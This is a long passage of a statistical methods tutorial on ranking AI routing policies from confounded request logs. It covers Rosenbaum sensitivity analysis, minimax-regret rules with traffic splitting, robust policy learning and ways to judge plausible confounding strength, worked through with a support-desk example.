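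A later paper, *Planning for gold* (Bekerman, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), studies treatments that might affect many outcomes. It uses the planning sample to predict a range for each outcome's tipping value in the testing sample, drops the outcomes whose range lies wholly below the chosen Γ, and applies Bonferroni to the rest. One failed test therefore doesn't affect the others. The paper's simulation had 200 people, 20 outcomes and five real effects, and it used a fifth of the data for planning and set Γ = 1.5. The method detected 64.8% of the real effects, compared with 58.3% for Bonferroni on the full sample and 65.9% for a procedure given the real effects in advance. The method isn't specific to outcomes, so an analyst could apply it to policy rankings, though nobody appears to have measured how well it works there.

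Zhao and colleagues' cross-screening method uses all the pairs for both planning and testing. It uses each half of the data to plan the tests for the other half, and each set of tests has an error rate of α/2. In a study of fish consumption with 234 pairs and 46 blood measurements, the conclusions about two measurements failed at Γ = 9 under Bonferroni but still held at Γ = 11 under cross-screening. The method does poorly with few hypotheses and many pairs, which is the desk's situation. A 2.5% test on half the pairs is equivalent to a test on all of them with a cut-off of 2.77, which is higher than the 2.64 that Bonferroni requires.

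### How many policies to compare

With G types of request there are 2^G policies, so four types give 16 policies and 240 ordered pairs to compare. Many of these comparisons are duplicates. Adding documents to a policy's list for system 1 changes its value by the same amount whatever else is on the list, and the test uses the same matched pairs each time. A comparison depends only on whether each type moves to system 1, moves to system 0 or stays where it is, so there are 3^G − 1 distinct tests, or 80 for four types. Correcting for 80 tests instead of 240 lowers the 5% Bonferroni cut-off from 3.53 to 3.23. In the retirement study, a single finding about blue-collar women likewise excludes all eight rules that leave them out.

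Even after duplicates are removed, ten types of request still give 59,048 distinct tests. A planned sequence doesn't divide α, so an extra candidate doesn't reduce the power of earlier comparisons if its own come late. But adding candidates makes it more likely that a poor one will look good in the planning sample and be placed near the front. Zhang and colleagues advise against including too many rules. They see the method mainly as a way to confirm a short list, which may come from a machine-learning algorithm that searched a much larger space.

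The list must be final before anyone looks at the testing sample. Suppose an analyst divides the desk's chat requests into 20 subtypes and proposes a policy that gives system 1 the subtypes where it did best. If the systems were equally good on every subtype and the assignments were random, at least one subtype would pass a 5% test at Γ = 1 about two times in three. At Γ = 1.5, with the desk's number of pairs, this would happen less than one time in ten. Because chance alone rarely produces a result that withstands moderate confounding, Zhao and colleagues say that a sensitivity analysis contains a hidden and enormous correction for multiple testing.

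That protection holds only if the real confounding is weaker than the chosen Γ. If hidden factors steered the more promising chat requests to system 1 with a strength of 1.5, each subtype would again have up to a 5% chance of passing at Γ = 1.5, and selecting the subtypes that passed would again produce false rankings. An analyst can safely search the planning sample, or an earlier log, for promising subtypes and then test the resulting policies on pairs not used in the search.

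With Bonferroni, a ranking that passes at one Γ also passes at every smaller Γ, so an analyst can draw diagrams for many values without further correction. In the planned sequence, by contrast, the order of testing changes with Γ. In the malaria study, for example, the comparison of the 20% rule with treating nobody came first at Γ = 1 and second at Γ = 2. A ranking could therefore appear at a large Γ and be missing at a smaller one because an earlier test failed there. The error rate holds for each diagram separately, so an analyst who wants to rely on one diagram should choose its Γ before running the tests.

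## Choosing among policies the log cannot rank

At Γ = 2, three policies, r₁, r₂ and r₃, are maximal given the log, and the support desk still has to decide where to send tomorrow's requests. The partial order does not rank these policies against each other, so the operator needs a decision rule. Every such rule includes an attitude to risk, which the operator cannot get from the data.

### Four rules for one interval

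Suppose the difference V(1) − V(0) lies between L = −0.02 and U = +0.06 at the Γ the operator considers plausible. System 1 could then be anywhere from 2 points worse than the incumbent to 6 points better. The regret of a choice is how much less value it yields than the best choice. L₀ and L₁ are the lowest possible values of V(0) and V(1). Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, gives formulas for the first three rules in this table.

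| Rule | Choose system 1 if | Choice for −0.02 to +0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent unless a rival dominates it | L > 0 | System 0 |
| Maximise the worst-case value | L₁ > L₀ | Depends on L₀ and L₁ |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | U > −L | System 1 |
| Minimise the worst-case regret against the incumbent | L > 0 | System 0 |

Under the third rule, choosing system 1 risks a regret of 0.02 and choosing system 0 risks 0.06, so system 1 wins. An operator who can split traffic at random does better still. If a share p goes to system 1, the regret is at most (1 − p)·U if system 1 is better and at most −p·L if it is worse. These are equal at

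p = U / (U − L),

which is 0.75 here. The worst-case regret is then −L·U/(U − L) = 0.015.

The fourth rule counts only losses relative to the incumbent, so any traffic sent to system 1 adds risk unless L is positive. With two systems, it gives the same result as the first rule. With several candidates, it picks the one with the largest guaranteed gain, while the first rule only lists the candidates that may replace the incumbent.

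The second rule, which maximises the worst-case value, requires bounds on each system's value because the interval for the difference does not determine the choice. If V(0) lies between 0.65 and 0.66 and V(1) between 0.64 and 0.71, the difference runs from −0.02 to +0.06, and the rule keeps system 0. If V(0) lies between 0.61 and 0.66 and V(1) between 0.64 and 0.67, the difference has the same range, but the rule picks system 1. The first case is more typical of an incumbent that handled most of the log, because few of its outcomes are unseen. The rule therefore tends to favour the system with the longer record.

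### The support desk at Γ = 2

The inequality behind the matched-pair test gave lower bounds on system 1's lead. Swapping the two systems' roles gives upper bounds of 31.5 points on code, 22.5 on documents and 10.5 on chat, ignoring sampling error. Weighting both sets of bounds by traffic gives the following figures, in points over all traffic. Regret is measured against the best of the four policies.

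| Policy | Guaranteed gain over r₀ | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ (nothing to system 1) | 0 | 18.3 |
| r₁ (code) | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| r₂ (code and documents) | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| r₃ (everything) | −1.2 | 3.0 |

Policy r₃ has the smallest worst-case regret, but it could leave the desk 1.2 points worse off than it is now. An operator who requires a guaranteed gain over r₀ can choose only r₁ or r₂. Both guarantee the same gain because system 1's lower bound on documents is zero, but r₂ has less than half the worst-case regret of r₁. So r₂ is the sensible choice for a cautious operator, even though the log cannot rank it above r₁.

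A compromise is to use r₂ and send a random 64% of chat to system 1. This lowers the worst-case regret to 1.9 points, and the possible loss against r₀ is 0.1 points.

A weakness of minimising worst-case regret without splitting traffic is that it tends to choose the same policy as an analysis that assumes no hidden confounding. At the desk, that policy is r₃. This happens because the condition U > −L holds when the midpoint of the interval is above zero, and the midpoint is usually close to the estimate from that analysis. In the hard-and-easy log from the first section, the interval at Γ = 4 runs from −31.0 to +25.3 points. Its midpoint is −2.8, so the rule picks system 0, which is actually 10 points worse than system 1. Splitting would send 45% of requests to system 1 and lose 5.5 points instead of 10.

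### When the rule splits traffic

The formula for p treats L and U as known. With a finite log, the minimax-regret rule randomises when the interval is wide relative to the sampling error, but not when it is narrow. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, solved a case in which an experiment has limited validity. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended the solution to a broad class of choices between two policies with normally distributed data.

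Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give an explicit version for hidden confounding. Let b be the estimated difference, σ its standard error, and k the most by which confounding could have shifted it. When k is at most √(π/2)·σ, or about 1.25σ, the rule picks the system with the better estimate. When k is larger, one optimal rule sends system 1 the share

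(b + ρ) / (2ρ), cut off at 0 and 1, where ρ = k·(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)),

and Φ is the normal distribution function. In the running example, b = 0.02 and k = 0.04:

| Standard error | Share sent to system 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 77% |
| 0.03 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 100% |

A noisier log leads to less hedging because the criterion averages regret over all the logs the operator might have collected. A noisy estimate already makes the choice vary across those logs, so the rule has to add less randomness than it does when the estimate is precise.

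Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules are optimal when k is large enough, and that the rule above randomises over the narrowest range of estimates among a large class of them. Yata's optimal rule splits traffic whatever the estimate, so two operators with the same data and the same criterion could route requests differently. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) uses a different criterion, the average of squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily, and finds that the optimal rule then always splits traffic.

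The rule also gives a second kind of tipping point, the largest k at which the operator should still switch completely. With b = 0.02 and σ = 0.02, this is 0.029, while the interval reaches zero at k = 0.02. An operator who minimises regret can therefore switch completely to system 1 even when k is somewhat above the value at which dominance fails. These thresholds are only a guide for Rosenbaum's model, because the width of its interval depends on the success rates.

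Opocher (2026) stresses in *Producing Policy Recommendations* that the guarantee applies to the procedure, averaged over possible samples, and not to the recommendation from any one sample. An operator has only one log, so the guarantee does not describe how well that operator's recommendation will do. Opocher also notes that the worst case is often degenerate and would be implausible in practice.

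### No rule is best under every criterion

A rule is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Without hidden confounding, discarding inadmissible rules removes many options. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their setting it removes none once the sign of the difference can be ambiguous, so even ignoring the log and flipping a coin is admissible. Maximising the worst-case value over all states that were possible before the data arrived typically means keeping the status quo regardless of the data.

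Cui concludes that under partial identification, each of the rules above is optimal only by its own criterion and can fail by another. Cui suggests that individuals might reasonably choose different rules. When the interval excludes zero, the rules agree, so risk preferences no longer matter.

Cui adds a paradox, in which tailoring decisions to groups produces a worse result than one decision for everybody. Two groups of equal size have success rates that a treatment raises by 20 points in both. There is no hidden confounding, but the analyst does not know that. The analyst bounds the effect with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only in that way. These bounds do not come from Rosenbaum's model. From Cui's probabilities they work out as follows:

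| Analysis | Bounds on the effect, in points | Choice that minimises worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| First group | −29.3 to +30.7 | Treat |
| Second group | −30.2 to +29.8 | Do not treat |
| Everybody together | −29.8 to +30.2 | Treat |

Following the separate analyses means the second group misses a treatment that would help it. The pooled analysis leads to the right decision for both groups, as an ordinary regression would have.

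The paradox is less puzzling given that all three intervals are 60 points wide and almost centred on zero, and that a shift of less than half a point decides the second group's treatment. Splitting treats about half of each group and loses about 10 points overall, as much as the separate decisions do, so it would not have helped. A routing policy that treats request types differently is suspect when the intervals for those types are wide and nearly the same.

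Cui advises running a standard analysis first and using the bounds to check it. In a survey of 3,010 young men, the recommendation under the standard analysis was education beyond high school for 2,106 of them, to raise their earnings. Applying the bounds, with living near a college as the instrument, reversed that recommendation for only 8. This is the fourth rule with the standard recommendation as the baseline, so it protects the operator from overreacting to possible confounding, but not from errors in the standard analysis that the bounds are too wide to reveal.

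### Learning a policy from a worst-case bound

So far the candidates have been fixed in advance. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, apply the fourth rule to a whole class of policies, such as decision trees of limited depth, and let an algorithm search it. They use the marginal sensitivity model, with its limit Λ. The method works like this:

1. Estimate the logging probability π(A, X) for each request and compute the weight w = 1/π(A, X).
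2. Let the true weight be anywhere from 1 + (w − 1)/Λ to 1 + Λ(w − 1). At Λ = 2, a request with π = 1/2 could count for between 1.5 and 3 requests.
3. For a candidate policy, find the weights in these ranges that make it look worst against the baseline. Sorting the requests by their contribution to the regret makes this quick, because the worst case gives the highest weight to every request on one side of a cut-off and the lowest to the rest.
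4. Adjust the policy to reduce that worst-case regret, and repeat.

The weights are rescaled within each system, so multiplying them all by the same factor changes nothing. If the policy class includes the baseline, the search can always return the baseline, which has zero regret. Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy is then no worse than the baseline, up to an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, provided Λ is at least as large as the real confounding.

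Kallus and Zhou's motivating case is hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that it cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the parallel clinical trial had to stop early because the disease became more common among women on the therapy. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the observational records and evaluated them on the trial, using blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment as the outcome. They report that methods that assumed no confounding did harm, while their own method avoided harm and still improved on treating nobody.

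*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* replaces the search for worst-case weights with a formula. For the outcomes a system did not produce, the formula gives weight Λ to the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) and weight 1/Λ to the rest. If users gave each rating from 1 to 5 equally often and Λ = 4, ratings of 1 get weight 4 and all other ratings get weight 1/4, so the unseen average could be as low as 1.5. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the best worst-case value, which is the second rule.

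The paper calls this equivalent to minimising worst-case regret against a baseline. That is true of its regret bound, which subtracts separate bounds for the two policies, but not in general. For example, the two rules pick different systems when V(0) is between 0.61 and 0.66 and V(1) is between 0.64 and 0.67.

In a simulation with two treatments and one hidden confounder, the paper measured how much each learned policy improved on random assignment. Both robust methods received the correct Λ. Higher figures are better:

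| True Λ | Standard weighting | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Λ = 2, the methods that ignored confounding outperformed the robust ones. At Λ = 6, the methods that ignored confounding had lost almost all their advantage over random assignment, and the new method gained more than twice as much as Kallus and Zhou's. Part of that difference comes from the methods' different goals. Kallus and Zhou's method returns to its baseline as Λ grows. That is a poor result when the baseline is random assignment, but an operator with a good incumbent policy may want it.

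A second test used a randomised stroke trial with confounding added. The experimenters dropped 60% of untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure readings. Among the remaining patients, the odds of having received aspirin rather than no treatment were 6.25 times higher for those with high blood pressure than for those with low blood pressure. But the new method did best with its parameter set to 24. The experimenters could see this because they had the trial's unbiased outcomes, but an operator with only a confounded log could not tune the parameter that way.

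### Learned policies and short lists

A learning algorithm can find combinations of features that nobody would have listed, and it returns one policy ready to deploy. It also handles more than two systems directly, whereas the matched-pair test compares two at a time and works best with a few candidates.

Unlike the test, the algorithm needs good estimates of the logging probabilities. The test avoids this because those probabilities cancel in matched pairs. The algorithm also gives no tipping value for each ranking, because it returns a policy for one chosen Λ, and a different Λ may give a different policy. Its error guarantee is also very loose. In the hard-and-easy example, with a smallest assignment probability of 1/3 and 60,000 requests, Kallus and Zhou's formula allows for an error of more than 12 points at 95% confidence, while the true difference between the systems is 10 points.

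These weaknesses matter less if the operator runs the algorithm at several values of Λ only to produce a shortlist, then tests the shortlisted policies on matched pairs from a later log. If none of the learned policies beats the incumbent at a plausible Γ, the operator has to choose using the decision rules above and specify how much possible loss to accept for a possible gain.

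## Judging how much hidden confounding is plausible

In the support desk's log, r₂ ranks above r₀ up to Γ = 2.26, but the operator can't tell from the log whether the real Γ was 1.2 or 5. To judge whether 2.26 is high enough, the operator needs outside information about how people and routers chose between the systems.

### Splitting Γ into two strengths

A bare Γ is hard to judge because it describes a confounder that predicts the outcome perfectly. In 2009 Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed how to translate it into two numbers that describe a more ordinary confounder, a step known as amplification. Frazier and colleagues restate their formula, which in the notation used here is

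Γ = (ab + 1) / (a + b).

Suppose that only one request in a matched pair has some hidden feature, and that the choice of system affects neither request's outcome. The routing strength a is the odds that the request with the feature went to system 1. The outcome strength b is the odds that this request had the better outcome, if the two outcomes differ. In that case, system 1 gets the better outcome if the request with the feature went to system 1 and did better, or went to system 0 and did worse, which has a total probability of (ab + 1) / [(1 + a)(1 + b)]. System 0 gets the better outcome with probability (a + b) / [(1 + a)(1 + b)], and dividing the first probability by the second gives the formula.

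For example, a = 2 and b = 1.75 give Γ = 4.5/3.75 = 1.2. If the hidden feature is that the user is an expert, these values mean the expert's request had odds of 2 to 1 of being the one sent to system 1, and odds of 1.75 to 1 of having the better outcome. A Γ of 2 could mean odds of 3 to 1 for the routing and 5 to 1 for the outcome, since a = 3 and b = 5 give 16/8 = 2.

When a and b are both above 1, Γ is smaller than either of them. As b grows, Γ approaches a, the value it takes when the feature predicts the outcome perfectly. A feature that less than doubles the routing odds therefore cannot produce a Γ of 2, however well it predicts the outcome.

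With success-or-failure outcomes, b is the odds ratio of success between requests with and without the feature. In the hard-and-easy example from the first section, easy requests had four times the odds of going to system 0, and six times the odds of succeeding there (80% against 40%). The formula gives Γ = 25/10 = 2.5, well below the 4 from the routing odds alone. Even 2.5 is cautious, because if both systems had system 0's success rates, system 1 would lose only 1.75 pairs for every pair it won. That ratio is below 2.5 because the two requests are equally hard in four pairs out of nine, while the formula allows for a difference in every pair.

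An analyst can also fix a and solve for the outcome strength that would overturn a ranking, b = (Γa − 1)/(a − Γ). For the desk's uncorrected tipping values this gives:

| Ranking | Tipping value | b needed if a = 2 | b needed if a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ above r₀ | 3.20 | no b is enough | 15 |
| r₂ above r₀ | 2.26 | no b is enough | 4.6 |
| r₂ above r₁ | 1.70 | 8 | 2.5 |
| r₃ above r₀ | 1.66 | 7 | 2.4 |
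| r₃ above r₁ | 1.35 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| r₃ above r₂ | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A b of 15 would raise a success rate from 50% to 94%, and a b of 4.6 would raise it to 82%. For comparison, in the benchmark by Manoharan and colleagues, one model passed 50% of medium front-end tasks and 25% of difficult ones, an odds ratio of 3. If the desk's log omitted a difference in difficulty of that size, and that difference changed the routing odds by a factor of 4, Γ would be 13/7 = 1.86, and only the first two rankings in the table would hold.

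### When effects vary, b depends on the system

The derivation assumed that the choice of system makes no difference to any request, which a policy comparison cannot assume.

In an invented example, confounding makes one of two equally good systems look better. System 0 succeeds on half of all requests, whoever sends them. System 1 succeeds on 70% of requests from experts and 30% of those from novices. The two groups are equally large, so system 1 also succeeds on half of all requests on average. Experts' requests go to system 1 with probability 2/3 and novices' with probability 1/3, which makes a = 4. In the log, system 1 therefore succeeds on 56.7% of its requests and system 0 on 50%.

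An analyst who looked only at system 0 would find that expertise does not predict success. The formula with b = 1 would then give Γ = 1, meaning no bias, although the log overstates system 1's advantage by 6.7 points. With system 1, the odds ratio of success between experts and novices is 5.4. Analysts who use amplification to judge a policy ranking should therefore check how well the hidden feature predicts success with each system.

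### Comparing hidden factors with recorded ones

Amplification makes Γ easier to picture, but the analyst still has to decide which values of a and b are realistic. Analysts often judge this by checking how strong the recorded features are.

Zhang and colleagues did this in their study of late retirement. They estimated how strongly each recorded characteristic predicted late retirement and how strongly it predicted good health at 70. To make the figures comparable, they scaled the measurements so that a two-standard-deviation change in a characteristic such as years of education counted the same as a switch in a yes-or-no characteristic such as smoking. They then plotted each characteristic's two strengths on the same graph as the curve of all pairs (a, b) that give Γ = 1.2.

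Every characteristic fell below the curve. Zhang and colleagues roughly reached the curve only by combining two of them into a hypothetical factor that both changed a person's smoking status and shifted education by two standard deviations. They call a confounder of this size moderately strong. But the comparison leaves out health before retirement, the most worrying confounder.

An analyst can make a similar comparison with the marginal sensitivity model. The analyst estimates each request's odds of going to system 1 from all the recorded features, then estimates them again with one feature left out. The largest factor by which any request's odds change is the Λ that would have resulted if the log had not recorded that feature.

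McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, warn that leaving out one feature at a time can mislead when several features carry the same information. Suppose the hard-and-easy log recorded difficulty twice, as a staff label and as a classifier's score, and the two always agreed. Leaving out either one would change nothing, because the other would take its place, and difficulty would seem not to have influenced the routing. Leaving out both would move the odds from 2 or 1/2 to 1, a factor of 2. Leaving out related features as a group is therefore safer.

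### Building the comparison into the bound

Analysts usually compute the tipping value first and look for a benchmark afterwards. McClean and colleagues see two faults in this. Analysts sometimes fail to justify which features they left out, and they rarely allow for sampling error in the benchmark itself. Their calibrated models instead put the benchmark inside the assumption,

U ≤ c · M,

where U is the amount of hidden confounding, M is the amount of confounding by chosen recorded features, and c is the number that the analyst varies. (The paper writes Γ for c, but it is a different quantity from Rosenbaum's Γ.) U and M can be measured in several ways, including by odds of assignment. In the simplest version, U is the error in the estimated effect, and M is how far the estimate moves when the analyst leaves the chosen features out.

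Suppose system 1 leads by 6 points after adjustment for all recorded features, and by 3 points if the analyst leaves out request type. Then M is 3 points. Ignoring sampling error, the ranking holds until c reaches 2, where the unrecorded factors would bias the estimate twice as much as leaving out request type would.

Sampling error can change this figure in either direction. Let the lead and M each have a standard error of 1 point, and use a one-sided 5% test:

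| Treatment of M | Largest c at which system 1 still ranks first |
|---|---|
| As an exact number | 1.45 |
| As an estimate whose error is independent of the lead's | 1.16 |
| As an estimate whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with the lead's | 1.56 |

In the last case, samples that overstate the lead also tend to overstate M, and the two errors partly cancel in the difference between the lead and c · M. Some correlation is likely because both estimates come from the same log. McClean and colleagues likewise find that accounting for this uncertainty can make a conclusion look more robust or less robust.

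The result still depends on the choice of M. If the analyst had left out the time of day instead, and the estimate had moved by only 0.1 points, the same 6-point lead would hold until c = 60. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could exploit this to make a fragile result look strong. They offer no general rule for choosing M, since the right choice depends on the subject, but an analyst who uses a calibrated model must at least state which M they chose.

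### Why recorded features can be a poor guide

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) makes the more basic objection that the true strength of hidden confounding can differ arbitrarily from any benchmark taken from the same observational data, even with unlimited data.

In AI logs, a benchmark based on recorded features can be too low because people often override a router based on something they know that the log does not record. That knowledge may explain their choices much better than any recorded feature. The benchmark can also be too high. If a log records the full prompt and the router used little else, whatever remains hidden probably influenced the router's choices less than the prompt did.

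If the operator has a specific confounder in mind, measuring it on a sample is better than borrowing a figure from another feature. For example, staff could read a few hundred logged conversations and label their difficulty, and the analyst could then use the labels to estimate a and b for difficulty. In the hard-and-easy example, the analyst would find a = 4, with b = 6 for system 0 and b = 9 for system 1. Labeling would not help with a confounder that nobody had thought of.

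### A lower bound from a randomised trial

A randomised trial can detect confounding without anyone having to name its source. De Bartolomeis and colleagues combine a trial with observational data under the marginal sensitivity model. Applied to two AI systems, their method has four steps:

1. Estimate system 1's average advantage from the trial.
2. For a chosen Λ, use the log to compute the lowest and highest average advantage that this Λ allows, for the same mix of requests.
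3. Reject this Λ if the trial's estimate lies outside the range by more than sampling error can explain. In a 5% test, that means by more than 1.96 standard errors, with the error of both estimates included.
4. Start at Λ = 1 and increase it until the test stops rejecting. The value at that point is a lower bound on the true Λ.

The repeated tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the bound exceeds the true Λ only if the test rejected that value, which happens at most 5% of the time in large samples. Rosenbaum's Γ is never smaller than Λ, so the bound is also a lower bound on Γ.

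The method assumes that requests with the same recorded features have the same average advantage in the trial and in the log, and that every kind of request in the trial also appears in the log. If the developer updated system 1 between the log and the trial, the effect of the update could look like confounding in the test.

The hard-and-easy example shows how much a trial might reveal. The table assumes a log of 60,000 requests (unlimited in the last row) and a trial whose estimate happens to equal system 1's true lead of 10 points.

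| Requests in the trial | Lower bound on Λ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.46 |

The true Λ is 2, but the lower bound from a trial of this kind would not reach it, because difficulty predicts success imperfectly. A hidden factor that predicted success perfectly could explain the gap between trial and log with a Λ of only 1.46. De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the hidden factor is the pair of potential outcomes, the lower bound can reach the true Λ. If the factor is unrelated to the outcomes, the bound falls to 1 however strongly the factor influenced the assignment. The second case is harmless for ranking because such a factor does not bias the comparison.

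They also tested the method on data with a known amount of confounding. In one case, they took a randomised marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, set aside part of it as the trial, and selected customers from the rest so that past spending influenced who seemed to have received an email. They then deleted the spending record. The true Λ was 5. The test did not wrongly reject larger values, but the lower bound was rather loose. The bound was closer to 5 when the deleted feature was more strongly correlated with the outcome.

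De Bartolomeis and colleagues' real-data example is hormone replacement therapy. As in Kallus and Zhou's example, the trial contradicted the benefit suggested by the observational study, here for stroke as well as heart disease. Researchers later found that the time since a woman had started the therapy was an important confounder. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used data on 16,608 women from the trial and 33,511 from the observational study. They analysed the observational data twice, once including women who had used the therapy for up to 20 years and once excluding previous users. Excluding previous users largely removes that confounder. The critical value in the table is the smallest Λ at which the observational data are compatible with no effect.

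| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Lower bound from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

They distrust the observational result when the lower bound exceeds the critical value, which happens in every row except the second. This fits the medical literature, where experts suspect that further confounders affect the results for stroke. A test for any confounding at all would have rejected all four results. But this is a single application, and the result in the second row depends on a difference of 0.008, with no allowance for sampling error in the critical value. The size of the critical values is more instructive. All are below 1.2, so very weak steering could explain the therapy's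 apparent benefit.

A lower bound can show that a tipping value is too low, but not that it is high enough. A trial of 100 requests would probably not detect the confounding in the hard-and-easy log, although the true Λ is 2. De Bartolomeis and colleagues add that their test misses biases that cancel on average, as would happen if the routing made system 1 look better on code and system 0 look better on chat. Confounding could also be much stronger among requests that the trial did not cover.

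The bound also applies to the strongest steering anywhere in the log. If it is 1.4, the desk should doubt its ranking of r₃ above r₂, which fails at 1.04, but the trial has not shown that chat requests were affected. If the trial represents all the traffic, the operator can estimate the policies' values from it directly. The lower bound is most useful when the trial covered only some customers or kinds of request and the operator has to rely on the log for the rest.

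### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Another objection is that Rosenbaum's analysis is too cautious, because its worst case assumes that the hidden factor matches the outcome perfectly in every pair. In the 1964 smoking study, the tipping value was 5.6 under this assumption and rose to 14.5 when Lin and colleagues required each man's probability of carrying a gene variant to lie between 10% and 90%.

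The 10% is the value of a second parameter, g, which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Lin and colleagues hold the potential outcomes fixed and treat the hidden factor as random. If the factor is binary, each request must have it with a probability between g and 1 − g. Setting g = 0 restores the usual analysis.

In the worst case that g permits, the request with the better outcome has the factor with probability 1 − g and its match has it with probability g. There are then three possibilities for the pair:

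- Only the request with the better outcome has the factor, with probability (1 − g)². Its odds of being the one that went to system 1 are Γ.
- Both requests have it or neither does, with probability 2g(1 − g). The odds are even.
- Only the other request has it, with probability g². The odds are 1/Γ.

Averaging over these, the request with the better outcome went to system 1 with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2g) · k/2, where k = (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1).

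The usual worst case is 1/2 + k/2, so the new parameter multiplies k by 1 − 2g. In the smoking study, a Γ of 5.59 corresponds to k = 0.697. With g = 0.1, the conclusion doesn't fail until k reaches 0.697/0.8 = 0.871, which corresponds to the higher tipping value.

Amplification leads to the same arithmetic. Rosenbaum and Silber's formula is equivalent to multiplying (a − 1)/(a + 1) by (b − 1)/(b + 1) to get k, so for matched pairs, choosing g has the same effect as choosing b = (1 − g)/g. A g of 0.1 corresponds to b = 9, so 14.5 is the routing strength that a confounder with an outcome strength of 9 would need. This calculation considers a weaker confounder with the same evidence against smoking as before.

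The size of the increase also depends on the factor being simply present or absent. If it can take intermediate values, and g restricts only its average level, the smoking study's tipping value rises to 8.84. The two versions differed less in a study of binge drinking and blood pressure, in which Lin and colleagues matched 206 frequent binge drinkers to people who never binged. For a combined measure of blood pressure, the tipping values were:

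| g | Factor with intermediate values | Factor present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 3.02 |
| 0.2 | 4.27 | 4.86 |

The relaxation helps most where a ranking is already robust. For the desk, a g of 0.1 with a present-or-absent factor would raise the tipping value from 3.20 to 4.79 for ranking r₁ above r₀, but only from 1.35 to 1.46 for r₃ above r₁ and from 1.04 to 1.05 for r₃ above r₂.

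Like Γ, g cannot be estimated from the log. For the gene variant, Lin and colleagues cite studies that found only modest associations with lung cancer, such as a 30% difference in the odds, so g = 0.1 is still very cautious. Difficulty is a much stronger predictor of outcomes for AI systems. In the hard-and-easy example, b is 9 for system 1, and g = 0.1 would leave no margin.

Lin and colleagues prove their results under the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody, which a policy comparison does not assume. For matched pairs, extending the results to average effects seems to need only a short argument. Fogarty's proof holds the potential outcomes fixed and requires only that each pair's assignment probability stay within known limits, which Γ and g together provide. But the restriction then becomes more demanding, because the hidden factor must be hard to predict even from the outcomes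 the request would have under both systems.

### Limits on average or typical bias

A few extreme requests can make the true Γ very large even if the rest of the log is nearly random. Lin and colleagues mention three earlier relaxations that address this problem. Hasegawa and Small (2017) limit the average bias over all pairs, Fogarty and Hasegawa (2019) limit the largest and the typical bias together, and Wu and Li (2025) limit a chosen quantile of the bias.

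The average version is easy to apply to success-or-failure outcomes when testing the hypothesis that the choice of system makes no difference to any request. Under that hypothesis, the expected number of wins for system 1 depends only on the average probability, over the untied pairs, that the successful request went to system 1. For a given average, the number of wins varies most when that probability is the same in every pair, so the usual test also covers pairs with unequal probabilities. The tipping value of 1.66 for r₃ above r₀ corresponds to an average of 1.66/2.66, or 62%.

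Suppose staff had pinned a system in 10% of the untied pairs, always in system 1's favour, and chance had decided the rest. Γ would be infinite, but the average probability would be only 55%, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.22, and the ranking would stand. If staff had pinned 30% of the pairs in the same way, the average would be 65%, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.86, and the ranking would fail.

By the same calculation, if 5% of the untied pairs could have had unlimited bias, the ranking holds as long as Γ was at most about 1.53 in the other 95%. An operator who knows roughly how often staff override the router can assess this condition more easily than a limit on the most extreme request. The result does not carry over directly to ratings, because the pairs with unlimited bias might also have the largest differences in rating.

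These relaxations allow the amount of bias to vary between pairs, but Lin and colleagues point out that the hidden factor can still match the outcome perfectly within each pair.

### Several outcomes and several confounders

Operators often judge systems on more than one outcome, such as whether the answer was correct and how the user rated it. Frazier and colleagues extend amplification to two versions of this case. In the first, a single hidden factor influences all the outcomes, with a separate strength b for each. In the second, each outcome has its own hidden factor and routing strength, and in the worst case the routing strengths multiply.

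Suppose that unrecorded difficulty affects correctness, an unrecorded style preference affects ratings, and each has a = 2 and b = 3. Separately, each gives Γ = 7/5 = 1.4. But if the same requests tend to have both features, their combined routing strength is a = 4, and Γ for each outcome rises to 13/7 ≈ 1.86. The desk's ranking of r₃ above r₀ would hold at Γ = 1.4 but fail at Γ = 1.86.

Frazier and colleagues conclude that when different outcomes have different confounders, an analysis with a single Γ can understate how sensitive a result is. Their method does not yet rank policies because, like Lin and colleagues' method, it tests the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on anybody, in this case for every outcome at once.

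## Where AI logs break the method's assumptions

Γ limits only how far hidden factors could have shifted the odds that a request went to one system rather than the other. Request logs can produce a wrong ranking for other reasons, and some of these also give that ranking a high tipping value, which makes it look robust.

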